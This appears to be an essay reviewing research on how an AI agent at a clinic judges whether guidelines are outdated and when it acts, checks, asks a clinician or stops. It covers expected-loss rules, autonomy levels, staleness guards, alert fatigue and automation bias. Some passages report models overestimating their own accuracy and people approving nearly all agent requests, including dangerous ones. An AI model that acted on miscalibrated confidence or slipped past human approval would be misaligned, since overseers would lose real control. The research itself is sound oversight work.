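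Whole guidelines show the opposite pattern, with a hazard that rises as they age. A Weibull curve through NICE's three-year and five-year figures has a shape parameter of about 3, and the older US guidelines give about 4. The timing of NICE's checks may explain part of this, but the hazard could also rise because reviewers may call a guideline out of date only after several of its recommendations have changed. An agent that applied the whole-guideline curve to a single recommendation would be too confident that it was still current in the first few years.

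Old text can also survive because people are afraid to remove it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions in files that tell coding agents how to work on a software project. The older an instruction was, the less likely somebody was to delete it. If people mostly deleted instructions because they had gone out of date, the deletion rate should have risen with age. Chakrabarti suggests that people forget why an instruction is there and leave it alone to be safe. Only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason, and files with recorded reasons had fewer wholesale rewrites.

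An agent that estimates how quickly claims go out of date from how often they are deleted or replaced could therefore mistake neglected claims for valid ones. The Spanish researchers avoided this problem by searching for new evidence themselves instead of waiting for the guideline bodies to act.

### How a check changes the estimate

Suppose the clinic's agent has a recommendation whose last evidence search was four years ago. Based on the Spanish figures, the recommendation has a 22.2% chance of being out of date. The agent then searches for new evidence. Assume the search finds 80% of real changes and wrongly flags 5% of recommendations that are still valid.

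It helps to imagine 1,000 recommendations of this kind:

| | Search raises an alarm | Search finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of date | 178 | 44 | 222 |
| Still valid | 39 | 739 | 778 |
| Total | 217 | 783 | 1,000 |

Of the 783 recommendations with a clean result, 44 are out of date, so a clean result lowers the chance from 22.2% to 5.7%. Of the 217 with an alarm, 178 are out of date, so an alarm raises the chance to 82%.

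This calculation is Bayes' rule. With *q* for the chance before the search, *s* for the share of real changes that the search finds and *f* for the false alarm rate:

Chance after a clean result = *q*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]

Chance after an alarm = *qs* ÷ [*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*]

The 80% is an assumption, but a 2015 study offers some evidence on how much a quick search can find. Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues (2015), in *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, tried two quicker searches on the same 113 Spanish recommendations. The first used fewer search terms and PubMed's built-in filters, except for a few questions that didn't suit this method and still got the full search. It returned about a third as many references as the full search and found new evidence for 22 of the 25 recommendations that needed an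 update. The second used only PLUS, a database of selected studies from more than 120 journals, and found new evidence for 10 of the 25.

| Search | Changes found | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 80% | 5.7% |
| Simplified PubMed search | 88% | 3.5% |
| PLUS only | 40% | 15.3% |

If PLUS found no evidence that a recommendation needed an update, the recommendation would still have about a one in seven chance of being out of date. PLUS did worst on prostate cancer, where it found evidence for only one of the seven recommendations that needed an update, because it covered few urology journals. An agent should therefore judge a search by how well it covers the claim's subject.

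Both percentages are also upper limits for an agent, because an agent has to find the important study and recognise that it is important. Martínez García and colleagues counted only whether the study was among the results, and experts had already decided which studies were important.

The false alarm rate matters just as much when the search does find something. If it were 20% instead of 5%, an alarm would raise the chance that the claim is out of date to only 53%. Mild warnings may be no more reliable than this, since most of the conclusions the RAND team graded "possibly out of date" needed no substantive change.

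Repeating the same search adds almost no information, because the second search would probably miss the same studies, such as those in journals the database omits. A second clean result would lower the chance that the claim is out of date from 5.7% to about 1.3% only if it were independent of the first. A different kind of check, such as looking for a replacement guideline, is more useful.

### Restarting the clock

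After a check finds no change, the agent should measure time from that check instead of from publication. Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) showed this in *ChurnBench* with an agent that used stored copies of a simulated company's data to answer 180 questions about its software licences. When the copies were made 28 days before the questions and never refreshed, 45 answers were wrong because the data had changed. When software refreshed each kind of data on a schedule, only 4 were wrong for that reason. With copies one day old, 7 were wrong for that reason, with or without the schedule.

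Errors also depended on how fast the data changed. With the schedule on, all four errors at 28 days came from prices, which the software refreshed weekly. Contract terms were 29 days old but caused no errors, because they rarely changed. For short periods, the chance that a fact is out of date is roughly its yearly rate of change multiplied by the time in years since its last refresh.

A refresh in this test copied the true value, so it removed all doubt. A literature search doesn't, so the agent should restart the clock only in part. If *q* is the chance left after the check and *a* is the claim's age at that point, the chance after a further period Δ is:

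1 − (1 − *q*) × *S*(*a* + Δ)/*S*(*a*)

In the example, *q* is 5.7% after the clean search at four years. The Spanish data stop there, but if the fifth year's loss is the same as the fourth year's, 4.3%, the chance that the claim is out of date is 9.7% one year after the search. Without the search, it would be 25.5%.

Going back to the first year's 8.0% loss would give 13.2%. That would be a mistake if claims like this one become safer with age, because checking an old claim confirms it but doesn't reset its age.

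Some facts also change back. A closed road reopens, or a drug returns after a shortage. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, allow for this in a system that decides which stored facts an agent should recheck. If facts stop being true at rate λ and become true again at rate μ, the chance of being out of date moves towards a long-run level:

*q*(*t* + Δ) = *q*∞ + (*q*(*t*) − *q*∞) × exp(−(λ + μ)Δ), where *q*∞ = λ/(λ + μ)

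If a road closes at a rate of 0.2 a year and reopens at 0.8, *q*∞ is 20%, so even years after the last check, the agent should think the road is probably open. If a claim never becomes valid again, μ is 0, *q*∞ is 100%, and the formula reduces to the one for a constant hazard.

Wu and colleagues also treat ordinary use as a check that takes no extra work. If an agent follows a stored route and arrives, the route was open. Such feedback is rare in medicine. A patient who feels well on a beta-blocker would probably have felt well without it, so the clinic's agent can learn almost nothing about the advice from a year of uneventful renewals.

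When an agent searches again to check a claim, it should count the claim's age from the date of the information it finds, which may be earlier than the date of the search. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) asked four companies' AI search services for eight constantly changing public numbers every 45 minutes for about three days. For most of the numbers, Google's typical answer was almost current, OpenAI's was about an hour old, xAI's was eight hours old and Anthropic's was eleven hours old. An eleven-hour delay hardly matters for a guideline but could matter for a drug recall.

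### Learning the rates from data

Nobody has measured a survival curve for most of the claims an agent uses. A common shortcut is to reduce the weight of all stored facts at the same rate as they age. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, argues that this can't work because a genetic test from five years ago may still be current while yesterday's blood pressure reading is not.

Karhade's system estimates a separate shelf life for each kind of fact from two signals:

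- **Velocity** is how often somebody records the fact. A hospital may measure blood pressure daily but do a genetic test once.
- **Volatility** is how much the value changes from one record to the next. The system converts each value into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance between successive lists.

The two signals combine in one formula, where *v* is velocity, σ is volatility, and the system learns the θ values from past records:

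τ = exp(θ₀ + θ₁*v* + θ₂σ + θ₃*v*σ)

This τ goes into the Weibull formula. A fact counts as out of date when a later record gives a meaningfully different value, and as confirmed when a later record repeats the same value. In one example, the shelf life is 98 days for a cancer treatment and 3,847 days for a tumour's mutation. A treatment recorded 130 days ago therefore has a 27% chance of still being current, while a mutation recorded 160 days ago has at least a 95% chance.

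To test the system, Karhade generated 118,247 artificial facts of four kinds, with typical shelf lives from 20 days to about eight years. Karhade then scored each method from 0 to 1 by how high in the search results it ranked the facts that were still current.

| Method | Score for the top five results |
|---|---|
| Ignore age | 0.274 |
| One decay rate for all facts | 0.015 |
| Separate rates for each kind of fact | 0.241 |
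| Rates also adjusted for setting and individual | 0.260 |

Using one rate was far worse than ignoring age. The full system made up most of that loss, but on this measure it never did better than ignoring age. In the top ten results, separate rates for each kind of fact were slightly more precise than no decay (0.266 against 0.248). The test is therefore good evidence against a single rate but weak evidence for the learned rates. Karhade also built the data so that facts go out of date at very different speeds, which was bound to put a single rate at a disadvantage.

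Karhade also fitted the model to edits of 107 Wikipedia articles and to the records of 1,163 patients. The hazard fell with a claim's age in every Wikipedia group with enough changes to fit a curve, and in nine of the ten groups of patient records. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which patients take in courses that end on schedule.

However, a program called Synthea generated these simulated patients' records, so the rates partly reflect the program's rules. The longest-lasting group included obesity and prediabetes, both of which real patients can reverse. The records also don't show how quickly medical evidence changes, as opposed to patients' details.

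A simpler method is to use the average time between past changes. *HALO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts facts into active and inactive groups and sets each group's half-life to half its average interval between updates. If the chance of a change stayed constant over time, the half-life would be 0.69 of the average interval, so HALO discards facts somewhat sooner than their past rate of change implies. Filtering out old facts this way raised the scores of five event-prediction programs by 0.01 to 3.8 points out of 100.

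History is less useful when a few items account for most of the changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) spent 89 days tracking a public list of tools that agents can connect to. Compounding the average daily rate of change predicted that 73% of the entries would change in that time, but only 19% did, probably because some entries changed repeatedly. Rechecking the 5% of tools that had changed most in the past caught only about 20% of the known tools whose descriptions changed later. New tools, which had no history, accounted for 43–51% of the changes.

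### A signal inside the model

A model's internal activity may also contain clues about which facts are likely to have changed. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six open models with 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company in a given year. The study used dated records to identify which answers had changed since each model's training ended.

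The researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it began to answer and trained a probe, a simple formula that weights and adds up these values, to separate facts that had changed from facts that hadn't. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, neither seen in training, the probe scored the changed one higher 80–93% of the time, depending on the model. Methods that measure whether a model is unsure or likely to be wrong did so 49–56% of the time on average, which is close to guessing. Models often repeat an old answer with full confidence, so their uncertainty is a poor guide to whether the answer is out of date.

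The strongest competitor ignored the model and used only the fact's history. It assumed a constant hazard:

Chance of change = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since training ended)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before training ended. Elbadry and colleagues then simulated an agent that could look up only 20% of the questions and counted how many outdated answers each method would catch.

| How the agent chose what to check | Outdated answers caught |
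|---|---|
| Probe for changed facts | 63% |
| Hazard from the fact's history | 49% |
| Model's uncertainty about the first word | 45% |
| Probe for wrong answers | 29% |

Choosing at random would catch about 20%. For facts that had never changed before, the history method did no better than chance, but the probe still ranked 78% of pairs correctly.

A model can't have learned about an event that happened after its training, so the probe may be detecting signs that a change was likely, such as several people being plausible answers. The researchers haven't established where the signal comes from, but they found that it depends on the model. When a post changed hands between two models' training dates, the older model almost always got the higher score on the same question, though each model had its own probe, trained on its own list of changed facts.

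The probe's main limitation for an agent like the clinic's is that it estimates whether the model's own knowledge is out of date. The clinic's problem is an old document, and nobody has shown that the same signal would reveal one. The probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, and medical guidelines were not among the facts tested. The probe was also less accurate for facts that rarely appear with dates in training text.

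### Where the estimates can mislead

These rates all come from past data, and the pace of change can shift suddenly. NICE's recommendations on COVID-19 drugs lasted a median of 335 days. Assuming a constant hazard, each had a 53% chance of changing within a year, compared with 8% for the Spanish recommendations. Some of the gap comes from NICE's broader definition of a change, but an agent that relied on the Spanish rate in 2020 would have been far too confident that COVID-19 drug recommendations were still current.

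Wu and colleagues tested how misjudging the rate at which facts change affects an agent, using a simulated world where facts change without notice. An agent that scheduled its checks by assumed half-lives succeeded in 68.3% of relevant steps when those half-lives were about right, but in only 46.7% when the real rates moved away from them. The *ERRAND* system, which revises its estimates as evidence comes in, stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. In another test, replacing its calibrated estimates with uncalibrated ones reduced success by 13 points, more than removing any other part of the system.

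An agent's estimates are calibrated if they match how often claims turn out to be out of date. For example, about a fifth of the claims it rates at 20% should be out of date. A clinic can test this by logging each estimate before a check and comparing it with the result. A few hundred checks would show whether the rates suit the clinic's own documents, which no published survival curve can show.

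The changes that matter most are often rare and abrupt, such as a regulator withdrawing a drug, and a smooth Weibull or exponential survival curve doesn't show when they will happen. The chance that the old beta-blocker advice needed revision rose sharply in August 2025, when two large trials reported together, and an agent could not have predicted this from the guideline's age. *BlindToChange* (2026) suggests that an agent could use news of coming events, such as an election that may replace an office-holder. In medicine, an agent could check trial registries, which list large trials years before they report. It could then raise its estimate of the chance that a recommendation is out of date when a trial on the same question is due to finish.

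If an answer depends on five claims that change independently, and each has a 5.7% chance of being out of date, the chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. One event can also make many claims out of date together. If all five rest on one court ruling or one trial, the chance that at least one is out of date is probably closer to 5.7%, but if that happens, the whole answer is likely to fail.

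An out-of-date claim can still lead to the right action. New evidence reversed the direction of only one of the 113 Spanish recommendations. The 22% is therefore the chance that a recommendation needs review, while the chance that its direction is now wrong is nearer 1%. The chance of a harmful action lies between the two, because a change in dose or patient group can matter even when the direction stays the same.

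*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) concludes that a check is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does. The claim "Beta-blockers for every survivor" is certainly out of date, but the agent should still renew the prescription for a patient with an ejection fraction of 35%. The agent therefore needs to estimate both how likely the claim is to be out of date and how likely the action is to be wrong for this patient.

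## When should an agent act, check again, ask a person or stop?

A 22.2% chance that a recommendation is out of date might be acceptable when an agent sends a reminder, but not when it orders chemotherapy. The right choice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and the resources needed to prevent one. Decision theory combines these into an expected loss, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results.

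### Comparing the expected losses

Suppose the clinic's agent has a recommendation whose last evidence search was four years ago, which gives the 22.2%. A new search costs 1 unit of time and money, and asking a person costs 10. If the agent acts on outdated evidence, the loss is *L*. As in the preceding section, assume that the search finds 80% of real changes and wrongly flags 5% of recommendations that are still valid. The agent has three options:

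- **Act at once.** The expected loss is 0.222 × *L*.
- **Ask at once.** The loss is 10.
- **Check, and ask only after an alarm.** The search raises an alarm 21.65% of the time and misses a real change 4.44% of the time, so the expected loss is 1 + 0.2165 × 10 + 0.0444 × *L*.

| Loss from acting on outdated evidence (*L*) | Act at once | Ask at once | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
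| 10 | 2.2 | 10 | 3.6 | Act |
| 100 | 22.2 | 10 | 7.6 | Check |
| 1,000 | 222 | 10 | 47.6 | Ask |

Checking is best when *L* is between about 18 and 154. At *L* = 10, the agent would act even after an alarm, because the expected loss from acting would rise only to 8.2, which is still less than the loss from asking. At *L* = 1,000, the agent should ask even after a clean search, because a 5.7% chance of losing 1,000 would remain, which is an expected loss of 57.

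*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to when an agent should ask the user a question. Its agent asks only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the user's effort in giving it. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

The choice also depends on how many changes the search finds. At *L* = 100, a search that found only 40% of changes, as the PLUS database did for the Spanish recommendations, would raise the expected loss from checking first to 15.6, so the agent should ask a person at once.

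*L* is the average loss across all the ways a claim can be out of date, many of which do no harm. If acting on outdated evidence causes a loss of 1,000 one time in ten and no loss otherwise, *L* is 100.

The table also assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption for a small model that can pass a problem to a stronger one. In its simplest form, the rule is that the agent should ask if its chance of being right is below *r* − *C*/*L*, where *r* is the helper's chance of being right and *C* is the cost of asking. At *L* = 100, the threshold is 90% if the helper is always right, so an agent with a 77.8% chance of being right should ask. If the helper is right only 85% of the time, the threshold falls to 75% and the same agent should act.

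### Do models follow this rule?

Models don't reliably make this trade-off by themselves. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model was given the accuracy of a simple prediction rule in similar cases. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person.

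The estimated accuracy at which a model would hand over half of its decisions was about 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted this threshold. Models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation.

In one test, the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for asking, so the models should have asked whenever their accuracy was below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time at first, and 87.1% once the researchers stated the penalties and let it reason for longer. They also trained a small Qwen model to write out the expected-penalty calculation, and it then chose correctly in almost every case. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it generated its own estimates and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

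These models are small by current standards, and newer ones may do better. But the calculation is simple enough for ordinary software, which would apply the same threshold every time. The clinic would still have to supply the costs and a well-calibrated estimate of the risk.

### Reversibility, urgency and the harm of waiting

If the clinic can undo a mistake, *L* includes only the harm done before somebody notices and the effort and expense of correcting it. An agent can therefore reduce *L* by taking a smaller step, such as renewing a prescription for one month and booking a review instead of renewing it for a year.

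Few of the actions agents now take seem to be irreversible. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's Claude model classified 998,481 actions by agents that the company's customers had built. It labelled only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A rule to ask a person before every irreversible action would therefore cause few interruptions. However, nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The share of irreversible actions could be higher in medicine.

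Being able to reverse an action helps only if somebody notices the mistake, and an unnecessary beta-blocker could go unnoticed for years.

Asking a person carries a larger penalty when the task is urgent. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) adds a penalty for every period a task remains unfinished. The person is available in each period with probability *a*, so the average wait is 1/*a* periods. If a doctor is free in one hour out of four and each hour of delay adds a penalty of 5, the average wait is four hours and adds 20 to the penalty for asking. The next table keeps *L* at 100 and leaves out the time the search takes.

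| Cost of waiting for the answer | Act at once | Ask at once | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2 | 10 | 7.6 | Check |
| 20 | 22.2 | 30 | 11.9 | Check |
| 200 | 22.2 | 210 | 50.9 | Act |

In an emergency, it can therefore be right to act on a four-year-old recommendation that the agent would check on an ordinary day.

Asking doesn't have to stop all other work. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other parts of the task to finish may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while it works. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Each failed search makes the next one less promising, however. If *p* is the chance that the records contain the answer and α is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is:

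*p*α(1 − α)^*k* ÷ [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*]

If *p* is 60% and α is 50%, this falls from 30% for the first search to 21%, 14% and 8% for the next three.

When several agents rely on one person for answers, one agent's question can delay another's more urgent one. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating the agents reduced total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

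If nobody is available to ask, the agent should stop when the expected loss from acting is greater than the harm of waiting. At *L* = 1,000, it should stop unless the harm of waiting is greater than 222. For the beta-blocker, a few weeks' supply would keep the patient on the drug until a doctor can review the case.

### From expected loss to autonomy levels

Developers need to turn these calculations into rules about what an agent may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The right-hand column applies them to the clinic.

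| Level | User's role | How the agent might handle a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Finds the guideline when the doctor asks for it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Checks the evidence while the doctor reads the patient's record, and both edit the draft |
| 3 | Consultant | Manages the renewal but asks for the doctor's views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Does everything itself, but needs the doctor's approval for consequential steps |
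| 5 | Observer | Renews the prescription, while the doctor can only read the log or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the model is, so a very capable agent can still work at level 1. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the same scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

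The scale describes how a whole agent works, but expected loss can differ from one patient to the next. The clinic should therefore set a level for each action and lower it when the evidence is in doubt. Four levels are enough for the renewals:

- **Act alone.** The patient's ejection fraction is 35%, and the case for a beta-blocker was never in doubt.
- **Check first.** The ejection fraction is 45%. Recent trials support the drug, but the agent should confirm that the current guideline does too.
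- **Propose for approval.** The ejection fraction is 57%. The agent prepares a short renewal, summarises the new trials and asks the doctor to discuss stopping with the patient.
- **Only inform.** The record contains no ejection fraction. The agent can't tell which advice applies, so it reports what is missing.

"Check first" has no equivalent on the five-level scale, because the user's role stays the same while the agent searches.

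Feng and colleagues warn that an agent at level 4 may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. It would be safer for the clinic to list those actions in advance than to let the agent decide each time.

### Age limits that depend on risk

Calculating an expected loss for every action may be impractical, and a simpler rule is to set a maximum age for the evidence. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Compliance*, describe such a system for financial checks, such as whether a customer is on a sanctions list. Evidence is fresh enough if:

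current time − time the evidence was observed ≤ maximum age

The maximum age of evidence depends on its source, its type and the risk of the transaction. For a low-risk transaction, the system may accept a recent saved result. A standard-risk transaction may need a newer result or a few live checks, and a high-risk one may need a live check of the source. News of a change, such as an update to a sanctions list, shortens the permitted age.

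If a source is unavailable, the system must not assume that the last result still holds. Depending on the policy, it can require stronger verification, send the case to a reviewer, or hold the transaction until the source is back. An outage can therefore stop high-risk payments while low-risk ones continue on evidence the system has already verified. The risk tier sets how thorough the checks must be, but a payment in any tier can pass or fail them.

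Executives of ChainIT, which sells such a system, proposed this design and report no test of it. They leave each organisation to set its own age limits, which it could estimate with the expected-loss rule. The table below uses survival figures from the Spanish recommendations and the same costs as before, on the assumption that the risk builds up evenly during the first year.

| *L* | Act alone if the last evidence search is no older than | Ask at once if it is older than |
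|---|---|---|
| 20 | Nearly 3 years | No limit within the 4 years of data |
| 100 | 3 months | No limit within the 4 years of data |
| 1,000 | About a week | 6 months |

At ages in between, the agent should check and ask only after an alarm. These limits are rough and depend on the subject. For evidence that changes as fast as NICE's recommendations on COVID-19 drugs did, the three-month limit would shrink to about ten days.

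An age limit also misses changes that happen before it expires, so the clinic would still need triggers for important trials and new guidelines.

### When old information is still safe

Blocking an action whenever something has changed would stop many actions that are still safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ShiftGuard, a test of agents that manage computer systems. In the test, an agent reads a record and proposes an action, but another program changes the data before the action takes effect.

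For example, an agent plans to publish a dataset that has passed its quality check. In one version of the test, the other program only updates an audit field, so publishing is still safe. In another, the data fail a new quality check. Both changes give the record a new version number.

The researchers wrote 16 operations of this kind, such as restarting a job or granting access, and ran them on a real database. They compared three guards that each check the data just before the action takes effect.

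| Guard | Blocks the action if | Harmless changes blocked | All attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | A counter for the whole database has moved | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | The record has a new version number | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | A condition that makes the action safe no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

Each guard was tested on 3,520 attempts, and none let an unsafe action through. Without a guard, 45.5% of attempts were unsafe. The condition check was therefore as safe as the other guards in this test, and it was far less disruptive.

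The condition check worked only for conditions that the researchers had written down. When they tested five hazards outside that list, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it or a file that another job had just started to use, the check missed all five in every trial. The other two guards each stopped three of the five, because those three changed the record itself. A broad check can catch a problem that nobody thought to list, but it also raises many false alarms.

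Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. The researchers added a rule that a file could be deleted only if no other job was using it. This worked when the other job had already saved its link to the file, but failed in all 100 trials in which the job was still saving the link. The unsafe deletions stopped only when the job and the program deleting the file had to wait for the same lock.

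The models' stated confidence was almost useless as a warning. In the main tests, when a safe proposal was compared with an unsafe one, the safe one had the higher confidence score only 40–57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models gave 87% of their proposals a score in the top tenth of the scale. They had no information about what had changed after they read the data, so their scores couldn't reflect it. The tests used open models with up to 31 billion parameters, but a stronger model would also lack that information.

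A wrong version number in a model's proposal can also weaken a guard. When the version check used the model's number, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe actions, compared with none when the software recorded the number itself.

What the agent learns after a block affects what it does next. In a further test, every retry would have been unsafe.

| What the agent was told | Agents that tried again |
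|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A safety condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed and its current value | 1.6% |

Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes in the test, so the safe completion rates don't predict how often these guards would block real work. They also wrote the guards and the rules for scoring them.

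The clinic could use both kinds of check. When a new version of the guideline appears, the agent should read what changed, which takes little effort. It should hold the renewal only if a condition the renewal depends on is no longer met, for example if the guideline no longer recommends the drug at this patient's ejection fraction. NICE's December 2024 update only added links, so the agent would check it quickly and not interrupt the doctor. The conditions behind a medical decision are harder to list completely than database rules, so the clinic should still require approval where a missed condition could do serious harm.

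### Do frequent stops make people click through?

An agent that keeps stopping to ask for approval may not save any time, and people may learn to approve its requests without reading them. Hospitals have dealt with this problem for decades, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions.

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Making an override harder doesn't necessarily prevent it. At a hospital described in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors needed a password from a pharmacist to override an alert, and they still overrode 65.3% of the alerts.

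Many overrides are correct, though. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies, in which reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors are careless or the alerts are poor.

Some alerts appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that reminds staff to verify a patient's home medicines at admission. It appears if a doctor mistakenly opens that task before the pharmacist has finished. Another alert appears by accident when an outpatient clinician opens a patient's record.

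Doctors may be especially likely to override alerts about repeat prescriptions. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had a record of earlier use, but only about 4% of the others. Earlier use without trouble is a fair reason to continue a painkiller, but a much weaker reason to continue a beta-blocker.

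Firmer stops change more prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 123,914 prescriptions that software at a Shanghai hospital flagged in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
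| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The levels covered different problems, so firmness isn't the only reason for the gap. A mandatory stop is also bound to succeed nearly every time. But reminders that required no response did almost nothing. The hospital used mandatory stops for fewer than 3% of the flagged prescriptions.

When a doctor gave a reason for ignoring a warning and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond. If no response came, the software issued the prescription. This happened with 221 of the 295 reviews that timed out. An agent should instead hold any action that needs approval if no one responds.

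People who supervise AI agents also approve most requests, including dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar step. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

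Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify asking users less often. The testers also had little to lose because they were working in a test environment. Still, the drop within a session is what we would expect if the objection were right. It also undermines the earlier calculation, which assumed a fixed loss of 10 for asking. At *L* = 1,000, if the person noticed only 13.6% of outdated recommendations, asking at once would have an expected loss of about 202, only slightly less than the 222 from acting.

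Asking can still work if the requests are few and give people something to judge. The same coding users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, perhaps because a plan involves a real choice. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, two pharmacists accepted 66 of 77 AI warnings, and 10 of their 11 overrides were correct. The study was small, and the pharmacists knew they were testing the system.

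This favours leaving the clinic's routine checks to software and asking doctors only when their answer could change the treatment. Each request should give a specific reason, such as "new trials found no benefit at this patient's ejection fraction", instead of "guideline may be out of date". The clinic should record how often each kind of request leads to a change. If doctors approve nearly all requests of one kind, somebody should review a sample to find out whether the requests are unnecessary or the doctors have stopped reading them.

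## Does handing the decision to a person solve the problem?

Asking a doctor to approve a doubtful renewal helps only if the doctor notices what the agent missed. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in fields such as aviation both act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems the system fails to flag. An agent working from an old guideline could cause either error, by proposing a drug the patient no longer needs or by failing to mention that the advice has changed.

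### How often do clinicians catch wrong advice?

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI predictions affected the decisions of 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment. Every clinician decided how to treat three patients without AI and then six with it. On decisions where the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the prediction.

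A second group, chosen at random, saw "the model defers to you" in place of these predictions. That recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians missed more treatments that patients needed than they had with no AI. The effect was strongest in those who hadn't used AI at work before. All of them had confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction didn't tell them whether the patient had the condition, so a clear explanation wasn't enough to prevent the effect. The researchers also decided which predictions to hide by using the known diagnoses, which a system in real use wouldn't have.

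Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in half of the cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group whose suggestions were error-free. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

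Showing the AI's reasoning has more mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's first answer was wrong | Radiologists gave the same wrong answer |
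|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5 of 20 cases | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 cases | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 7 of 20 cases | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI. But they repeated GPT-4's wrong answers about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis, and GPT-4 gave them slightly better answers. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect when the analysis included only cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The ranked list looks much worse, but its wrong answers came from different cases, which may have been harder.

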